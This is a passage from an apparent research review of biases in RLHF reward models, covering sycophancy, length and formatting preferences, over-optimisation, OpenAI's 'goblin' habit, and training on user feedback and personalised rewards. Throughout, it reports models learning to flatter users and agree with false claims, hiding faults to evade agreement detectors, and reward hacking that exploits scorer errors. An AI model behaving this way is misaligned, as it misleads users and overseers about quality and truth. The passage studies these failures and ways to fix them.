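In the worked example, M₁ / M₀ is exp(0.5 × β), so λ is 0.5 at any optimisation strength. The penalty cancels the lead, so flattery stays at 30%. Training can still favour the better critiques within each group. The researchers proved that this correction gives the policy closest to the result of ordinary RLHF among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base.

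The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what is already there. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers suggest using one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. This controls the average, but sycophancy could still grow on some prompts while falling on others.

The correction also needs a detector for agreement and a way to tell whether the user is wrong. Both are difficult with an essay, because the user may not say that she thinks her draft is good, and "this is a strong start" could be fair encouragement or soft agreement. If the detector misses some forms of agreement, training will tend to make those forms more common. For example, the model might stop calling essays compelling and instead leave out their worst faults.

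Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia have not tested their penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar agreement score from the reward. It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

### Whether preference training can avoid sycophancy

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that sycophancy is built into training on positive preferences. Which answer is better depends on the person, the purpose and many interacting qualities, and a choice between two answers loses most of that information. Agreement with the user remains as an easy sign of quality, so a model learns to agree. Cheng concludes that collecting more preference data cannot solve the problem. He recommends training models mainly on what is wrong with an answer,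 because errors such as a false fact or a contradiction are easier to define and check.

The loss of information is real, and more ratings from the same biased raters won't remove their bias. But training amplifies sycophancy only when agreeing answers have the advantage in reward, and reduces it when correcting answers do, so the theorem does not support the claim that sycophancy is unavoidable. In the public reward models, correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a user's moral claim was invalid. Different raters and instructions can therefore produce a different reward.

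Switching to negative feedback doesn't solve the problem by itself, because only differences in reward matter. If thumbs-down ratings lower the score of candid critiques by 0.5, flattery gains the same advantage as if its own score had risen by 0.5. Cheng's proposal works better when someone can check an error independently of whether the user liked the answer.

Some of Cheng's evidence is also weaker than he suggests. His position paper contains no experiments. He cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, but they found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged it. He also treats KTO's success as evidence that disapproval should count for more than approval. KTO did work well with few approved answers, but Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when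 approvals had at least as much total weight as disapprovals.

AI judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading rules for them. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

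The team then trained copies of a small Llama model to score well under these rules, and other copies under rules that favoured the opposite of each value. The first group wrongly agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often than the second after 10 training steps, and 2.95 points more often after 1,000. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference was positive for some values and negative for others. This fits the theorem, since the effect depended on what the rules rewarded and grew as training continued.

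Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by listing errors. A developer can check whether a critique of the essay mentions the contradiction between the two halves without asking whether the user liked the critique, but how bluntly to state the contradiction still depends on somebody's preferences.

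## When length, style and flattery earn the reward

A reward model learns from records of which answer people chose, without their reasons. Suppose they pick a long critique with headings over a short, careless one. They may have wanted the extra substance, but length and headings predict the choice just as well and are much easier to detect. If the better critiques in the training data are usually longer too, the data can't separate the two explanations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because many different scoring rules fit the same choices.

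Training amplifies even small advantages in reward, and it favours whatever raises the score most easily. For example, a model can add headings to every critique long before it gets better at finding contradictions in essays.

### Length

In the classic study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models with RLHF on three kinds of comparison: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic pairs of chat replies. Answers became longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, the team compared answers of similar length from before and after training. They also ran a version of RLHF without a reward model, in which an answer earned reward only for coming close to a target length.

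| Training data | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate of RLHF over the original model | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Chat replies | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on general questions, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference by discouraging repetitive padding, so the model had to add descriptive detail to reach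 the target length.

The training data favoured length only mildly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.55 to 0.72. The team followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models learned little from most of them. The models' confident predictions were mostly for pairs where the longer answer was preferred. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher.

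Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for longer answers, and some have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems with concise and wordy versions of the correct answer. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer scored higher than a wordy correct one.

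### Lists, bold text and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, isolated formatting by taking answers that contained a feature, such as bold text, and removing only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature and had several models judge them. A judge that ignored formatting would choose each version about half the time. These are the percentages for the version with the feature:

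| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 28.5 |

All four favoured bold text but differed on emoji, and FsfairX gave lower scores to responses that used them. People voting on Chatbot Arena also favoured bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, and showed no preference for emoji or links.

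Very little data is enough to create such a bias. The team removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of about 71,600 comparisons, trained a reward model on the rest, and found that it chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, with the list version marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 pairs, the model chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same share of bold pairs raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

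The models the team trained with these rewards then picked up the bias. The bias grew most when training ran in rounds. In each round, the model wrote new answers and the reward model scored them, and the next round started from the result. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much formatting as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and later rounds added more.

Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is a problem only when it outweighs content. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a test on which many reward models do little better than chance in the hardest setting, where style no longer helps to identify the better answer.

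### Flattery and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour flattery more than people do. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each result without the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair were its rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the team compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

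The sycophantic answers opened with lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People chose them about half the time, and the reward models chose them slightly less often. But the general-purpose judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore add a bias that the raters didn't have.

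Although the totals were similar, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured much more than people did. Across all five features, the presence of a feature had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive one with the reward models' (+0.36).

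Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements do well because they are hard to prove wrong. "Your argument could go deeper in places" fits almost any essay, but "your fourth paragraph contradicts your first" could be wrong.

These tests measured a flattering tone, while Fein and colleagues tested agreement with false claims. They used only questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers also lowered the models' accuracy at picking them by 22.6% on average.

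### When the score rises and quality falls

A higher average reward doesn't guarantee better answers, because strong optimisation can exploit the reward model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

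The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. For best-of-N selection, its change followed a simple curve:

gold score gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, *a* is the initial rate of improvement, and *b* determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at *d* = *a* / (2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain is 1 at *d* = 2, 0.75 at *d* = 3 and 0 at *d* = 4. The team chose this curve from experiments with *N* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *N* up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain rose and fell similarly, but the formula had log *d* in place of the second *d*.

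Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A stronger KL penalty only stopped training earlier. At any distance from the base policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

If training on critiques follows this pattern, the early gains might come from removing rambling and irrelevant advice, and the later losses from adding compliments. However, the gold model was itself a substitute for people. If both it and the proxies gave higher scores to longer answers just for their length, the experiment counted length as quality and missed some of the harm.

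### Style in public rankings

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a widely cited ranking of models. In the votes that Zhang and colleagues analysed, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, which could reflect extra substance, padding or both. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a ranking that adjusts statistically for length and formatting. Zhang and colleagues also reduced a reward model's preference for bold text and lists, which changed how it ranked the models they compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from third place to first, and Llama 3.1 405B fell from first to second.

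In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released for download ranked far lower. The site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They also published more than 2,000 comparisons between models, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emoji.

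### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins back to a reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, though neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

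ChatGPT mentioned the creatures more often with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the mentions concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for this customisation option included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

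OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward that the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored the answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were within each dataset.

The developer wrote this reward for a customisation feature rather than deriving it from user ratings, and creature metaphors happened to be an easy way to sound playful. Users' complaints did, however, lead the company to look for tics.

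The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through its training data. The reward made playful answers more common, and some of those mentioned creatures. The company then reused some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to produce the same words. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with unusually large numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of the spread came from reused answers rather than the original training.

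The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's context. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after these fixes.

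The habit also appeared outside OpenAI's products. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Chatbot Arena's operators, who saw it in their own traffic, where no instruction suppressed it. About an hour of testing for the post produced no goblins in simple one-message chats, so the habit seems to have depended on the kind of conversation.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether habits learned under one system prompt spread to others. They trained small open models to mention goblins, and to show three other behaviours, under 15 different prompts. When the training prompt was close to the model's default, such as "You are a helpful assistant", the goblins appeared almost everywhere. When it evoked a more distinctive character, they tended to stay with that character. Earlier training also mattered. In one test, goblins were 63.5 percentage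 points more common under the training prompt than under others, but when the team first trained the same habit with no system prompt, the gap shrank to 4.8 points. Reusing goblin-filled answers as general training examples could have spread the Nerdy habit in a similar way at OpenAI, though nobody has tested this on its models.

Zhao and colleagues also contained such habits by adding a KL penalty that keeps the model's behaviour under a reference prompt close to what it was before training. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2%, and the models kept their accuracy gains.

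### Controlling length

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract points for each extra word. In the 2023 experiments, this often stopped training from raising the reward. It worked only for chat replies, where it cut the average length from 94 tokens to 72, but the resulting model won 44% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF.

A penalty can also replace one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model and deducted points for every 100 tokens. Answers got shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice results stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy barely changed, so the penalty was the cause. A developer who penalises long critiques might likewise get short, overconfident ones.

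Zhang and colleagues used a more targeted method that splits the reward in two. They trained one part to track formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, so a developer can discard the first and keep the second. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on other tests stayed about the same. By contrast, deleting all the formatted answers removed 57% of the training pairs and made the reward model worse.

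### Balancing the comparisons

Developers can also change the data so that a surface feature no longer predicts which answer is preferred. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. This worked well for technical questions, where answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 257 with ordinary RLHF, and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF's answers. For general questions, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For chat replies, the correlation with length hardly changed.

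Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs. Where neither answer in a pair had a particular fault, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected one to include it. This gave the reward model examples of vague or flattering answers being rejected. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and for vagueness it fell by 22.8 percentage points. For sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattery less often than people did and the new pairs widened the gap. That rise isn't necessarily a failure, because if people choose a flattering critique half the time, a developer may not want the reward model to match them.

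A method that needs no retraining also failed to fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues found the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. This reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and the order of options. But they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

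### Auditing rewards and filtering reused answers

OpenAI's check with Codex works for any feature someone thinks to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for features nobody has named. From 50 scored pairs, it found six patterns that seemed to earn undeserved reward, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining against such patterns improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

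An audit of existing answers can still miss what happens once training starts. Lamparth and colleagues proved that auditors cannot determine from any score on a fixed set of answers whether a fix removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected, even if they know the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published fixes they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the new answers.

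Filtering reused answers interrupts the loop later, before one model's habits become the next model's training examples. A word search can find goblins, though OpenAI still had to make exceptions because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. Flattery is harder to filter because no keyword identifies it. A filter that removed every critique containing the word "compelling" would discard deserved praise and keep a critique that flatters the writer by leaving out the contradiction.

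## Training on written corrections and for individual users

A reward score can show that one critique was better than another, but not which sentence made the other worse. Written corrections often contain that information, and several recent methods train on them without first converting them into ratings. Some of these methods also learn separately from each user.

### How "I said YES or NO only" trains a model

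Suppose a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The model can already interpret this complaint, and with it in context would probably write just "YES", even though nobody has rated the first answer or written a better one.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this ability into a training method called self-distillation. Distillation usually means training a model to imitate a stronger one. Here the stronger model is the same model with the user's next message in view. The method has four steps:

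1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The system adds the reply to the original request, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance.
3. The model calculates the probability of each token in its original answer twice, with and without the added message. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. An update to the weights makes a token more likely if the message raised its probability, and less likely if the message lowered it.

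For the token yᵢ, the direction and size of the push are

Aᵢ = log( P(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

Here *x* is the conversation up to and including the request, *o* is the user's follow-up, and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ are the earlier tokens of the answer. With invented probabilities, the start of the example might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Push |
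|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| , (comma) | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have stopped there. After the comma, "water" is a natural next word with or without the complaint. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the method to maximising reward. Suppose users chose each reply for the reward it brought them, and the model revised its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Then the log ratio for a whole answer, averaged over possible replies, would equal the user's hidden reward minus a correction term. The formula behind DPO is similar, but its correction term is the same for every answer and cancels out. Here the term can differ between answers, so raising the log ratio is not quite the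 same as raising the reward.

In the essay conversation, "be more critical" would probably make words such as "compelling" less likely in future critiques, while "Love this, thank you!" would probably make them more likely, because positive reactions also produce a strong signal. A user can therefore train the model to flatter without clicking a thumbs-up.

Unrelated messages have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the push was close to zero for every token. However, the team found that a change of topic sometimes counted as weak approval, so a user who gives up on a poor critique and asks about something else could slightly reinforce the critique.

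### Results from real conversations

For their main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a set that Shi and colleagues had selected from WildChat because the conversations contained feedback. These included roughly 50,000 answers with a follow-up. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried training on a random WildChat sample of the same size. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

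| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B (DPO version), selected | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

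Most of the gains are modest. The smaller Qwen model improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts, which cover maths and coding. Training on the random conversations helped less than training on the selected ones but did little harm, which matters to developers who can't inspect every chat.

The models improved because of the users' replies in the logs, even though the users were reacting to another model's mistakes. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

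### Adapting to one simulated user

The same method can train a separate model for each person, using only that person's replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners, and Qwen3-4B was trained on its replies. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original, and after 200 it won more than 95%. The adapted model also matched or beat a copy of the original that had the user's full preferences in its prompt.

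The model could also unlearn a preference. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 exchanges for each, and kept the earlier ones. One of the three was a dislike of filler praise such as "Good question", so this kind of training can reduce flattery when the user objects to it.

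These results show fast adaptation to style, but the test could not detect a loss of accuracy because the judge was told to compare only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and to ignore factual correctness. In the summary experiment, the same model played the user and judged the results. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time, because the method does not separate harmless from harmful feedback.

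### Rewrites and personas

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines corrections with information from each user's past conversations. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, calls its approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). A language model first reads a user's past conversations and writes a persona, a short summary of what that person tends to want. Training then works in one of two ways.

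The first uses follow-ups that contain feedback, which made up 26.5% of user messages in WildChat. The model rewrites its earlier answer using the feedback, and the rewrite is treated as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Training then uses DPO with the persona added to the context, so the model can learn that a harsh critique suits one user without learning to give one to everyone.

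The other way works for requests without follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores each one with the persona as part of its input. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form the pair.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with the one ChatGPT had originally given. These are the percentages of comparisons that the Llama models won when they answered without seeing a persona:

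| Training | Fit with the user's persona | Following the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites that ignore the follow-up | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward that ignores the persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward that uses the persona | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training that used no information about the user. Adding follow-ups to the rewrite training raised scores by 5.7 points, and adding personas to the reward training raised them by 3.4. Including the persona in the prompt at answer time made answers fit the user better, but the models followed requests slightly less well. On standard benchmarks, where there is no particular user to fit, the persona-based reward did about as well as the generic one.

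In a small study, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. This confirms that training helped, but it doesn't show how much personalization contributed, because people compared the models only with the original.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the team kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers in between. The users' complaints therefore referred to answers that the model being trained had not written, so "Make it shorter" could follow an answer that was already short.

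Such mismatches may be one reason filtering mattered so much. Training on guided rewrites raised the overall score by 23.4 points with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. One filter discards a rewrite if the reward model scores it below the original. This can remove harmful suggestions, but it also lets the reward model's score override the user's request. If the flattering critique of the essay scored higher, the filter would discard the harsher one that the user had asked for.

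Precise feedback can help even when it doesn't include the solution. In a separate experiment, simulated users told the model only where its maths had gone wrong, for example "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### Sorting corrections before training

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. A user might write, "You missed that my second half contradicts my first. Use a cooking analogy to explain it, and then write me a poem." The first sentence should change how the model critiques essays in general, but the analogy suits only some readers and the poem has nothing to do with the critique.

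Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, published a method in August that separates these parts. Called SLIFT, it splits each message into single points and compares each with the original request:

- A Fix is something every fully correct answer must do, such as noticing the contradiction.
- A Spec is a compatible preference that a correct answer could leave out, such as the cooking analogy.
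- A Null gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as the request for a poem.

Bare praise such as "Love this" would probably count as Null, because it doesn't mention any property of the critique. Praise for a specific property, such as "I love how short this is", would more likely count as a Spec. Under these rules, the sorting step would ignore some of the praise that ordinary self-distillation rewards.

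SLIFT then trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The Generalist learns from Fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's draft, and either approves the draft or writes a short instruction for improving it. If it writes an instruction, the Generalist revises the draft once.

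When Qwen3-8B sorted real conversations, 19.4% of the points were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were Nulls. Only the Fixes supported a change to the model's default behaviour, and their small share fits the finding by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that many complaints reflect one person's taste.

On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages reached only 49.6. For the larger Ministral 3 14B, SLIFT raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, while ordinary self-distillation lowered it to 48.7. After training on real conversations, Ministral improved by 3.8 points on IFEval, 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and about one point on new questions from the same collection of chats.

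Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When the Generalist learned from both Fixes and Specs, Ministral's MemoryBench score fell from 53.2 to 51.1. Training the Specialist without examples of drafts to leave alone cut the IFEval score from 69.7 to 57.6, below the untrained model's score of about 66.

In the same study, simulated users gave feedback that was relevant, specific, clear about the problem and possible to act on for 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. A model that adapts to a simulated user in 50 exchanges may therefore need many more with a real one.

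### One reward for each user

Sorting feedback does not settle whose preferences should decide a matter of taste. An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices. Suppose four in five users prefer gentle critiques and the rest prefer blunt ones, so 80% of comparisons favour the gentle critique. The Bradley-Terry model then gives gentle critiques a reward 1.39 higher than blunt ones. If the base policy writes equal numbers of each, training at β = 1 makes 80% of critiques gentle. Training at β = 4 makes 99.6% gentle, so users who prefer blunt critiques almost never get one without asking.

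A personalised reward model replaces the single score r(y) with r(y, u), which also depends on the user u. Training on that score gives each user a separate ideal policy.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight approaches to reward modelling. The simplest trains a separate reward model for each person, using only that person's choices. This can capture unusual tastes but needs a lot of data. Another trains one shared model with a learned code for each user. It tries to predict each choice twice, once with the user's own code *u* and once with a generic code u₀, and training minimises

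−[α × log P(w beats l | u) + (1 − α) × log P(w beats l | u₀)]

The weight α determines how much the individual user counts relative to everyone else, with a larger α fitting that user more closely. A third approach, Group Preference Optimization, trains a model on many users' preferences to predict a new user's from a few examples.

### What personalised rewards gain and cost

Personalisation helps more when people disagree more. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the gap between methods reached 36% when simulated users were designed to have opposite preferences. Nearly all the methods performed about the same on summaries judged by five real annotators, who mostly agreed. The shared model with user codes was the most accurate overall and beat separate reward models by up to 6%.

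Average accuracy can hide how poorly a reward model captures one user's preferences. For one simulated user, the majority's choice matched the user's preference only 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. The ordinary reward model failed to capture this user's preferences. A separate reward model preserved them, but the shared model did so only partly, despite its higher average accuracy.

With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, Group Preference Optimization performed nearly as well as a separate reward model trained on all of that user's data. But even 30 comparisons is a lot to expect, because most users rarely rate anything.

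Personalisation also made the reward model less accurate in other areas, an effect Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". When they took a reward model that already worked well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices, its accuracy in those areas fell by up to 20%. The loss was large with the two synthetic datasets, where users disagreed strongly, and negligible with the summaries. The test measured how well the reward model chose between answers, so it does not show how an assistant trained on those rewards would behave.

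The two synthetic datasets also make personalisation look easier than it is, because their users never contradict themselves. In one dataset, the users are existing reward models. A real person may prefer a gentle critique one day and a blunt one just before a deadline.

In a newer test, AI judges still had trouble predicting personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, one answer covered the points that mattered to a particular user and the other avoided them. Human raters gave both high marks for general quality. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the answer that suited the user 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject.

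Even that figure partly reflects general quality, because most judges did not see the user's history. The answers that missed the user's points were also rated less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with about 4.9 for the others. Gemini wrote both answers in every pair, which may also have helped it.

Reward models trained specifically for personalisation did worse, at 49–68%, though the comparison puts them at a disadvantage because they had learned from a different dataset and the benchmark had only one question per user. Adding a user's past questions to a reward model's input lowered accuracy. When a second model first turned that history into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. This may help explain why the personas in RLHI worked, since they were summaries of preferences rather than raw chat logs.

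### Representing a user or agreeing with her

Besides being convenient, personalised rewards could give more people influence over how a model behaves. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which typically fewer than 100 people supply the feedback, under guidelines written by a few developers. Their judgements then shape answers for hundreds of millions of users. As a result, models can default to one culture. For example, a model asked about weddings described mainly Western ones. Personalisation could serve people with other values, dialects or needs even when they are in the minority.

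Jin and colleagues summarised the histories of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% preferred full, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. A reward averaged across users would disappoint many of them whichever style it favoured. Personalising tone would bring much less benefit, because 85% preferred a serious style and only 5% a casual one.

The main objection is that a reward model trained on one person's reactions can learn that person's wish for agreement along with their taste. Suppose the user with the essay picks the flattering critique in 75% of comparisons. Her personal reward model scores flattery 1.1 higher than candour, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example of pooled ratings. Training at β = 1 then raises flattery from 30% to 56% of her critiques, compared with 41% using the pooled ratings. For someone who picks the candid critique 75% of the time, the same training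 lowers flattery to 12.5%. Personalisation would therefore help people who already want criticism and make things worse for those who avoid it.

Kirk and colleagues raise a similar concern about feedback loops that amplify a person's existing views. They add that a model adapted to a person's reactions may not do what that person would endorse on reflection, particularly when it infers their preferences without asking. Many such feedback loops across a society could deepen political divisions.

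A large test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues supports part of this concern. They gave 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement, such as a user's mistaken claim, and sometimes put a one-paragraph user profile directly before the message. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match and not just to the presence of a profile.

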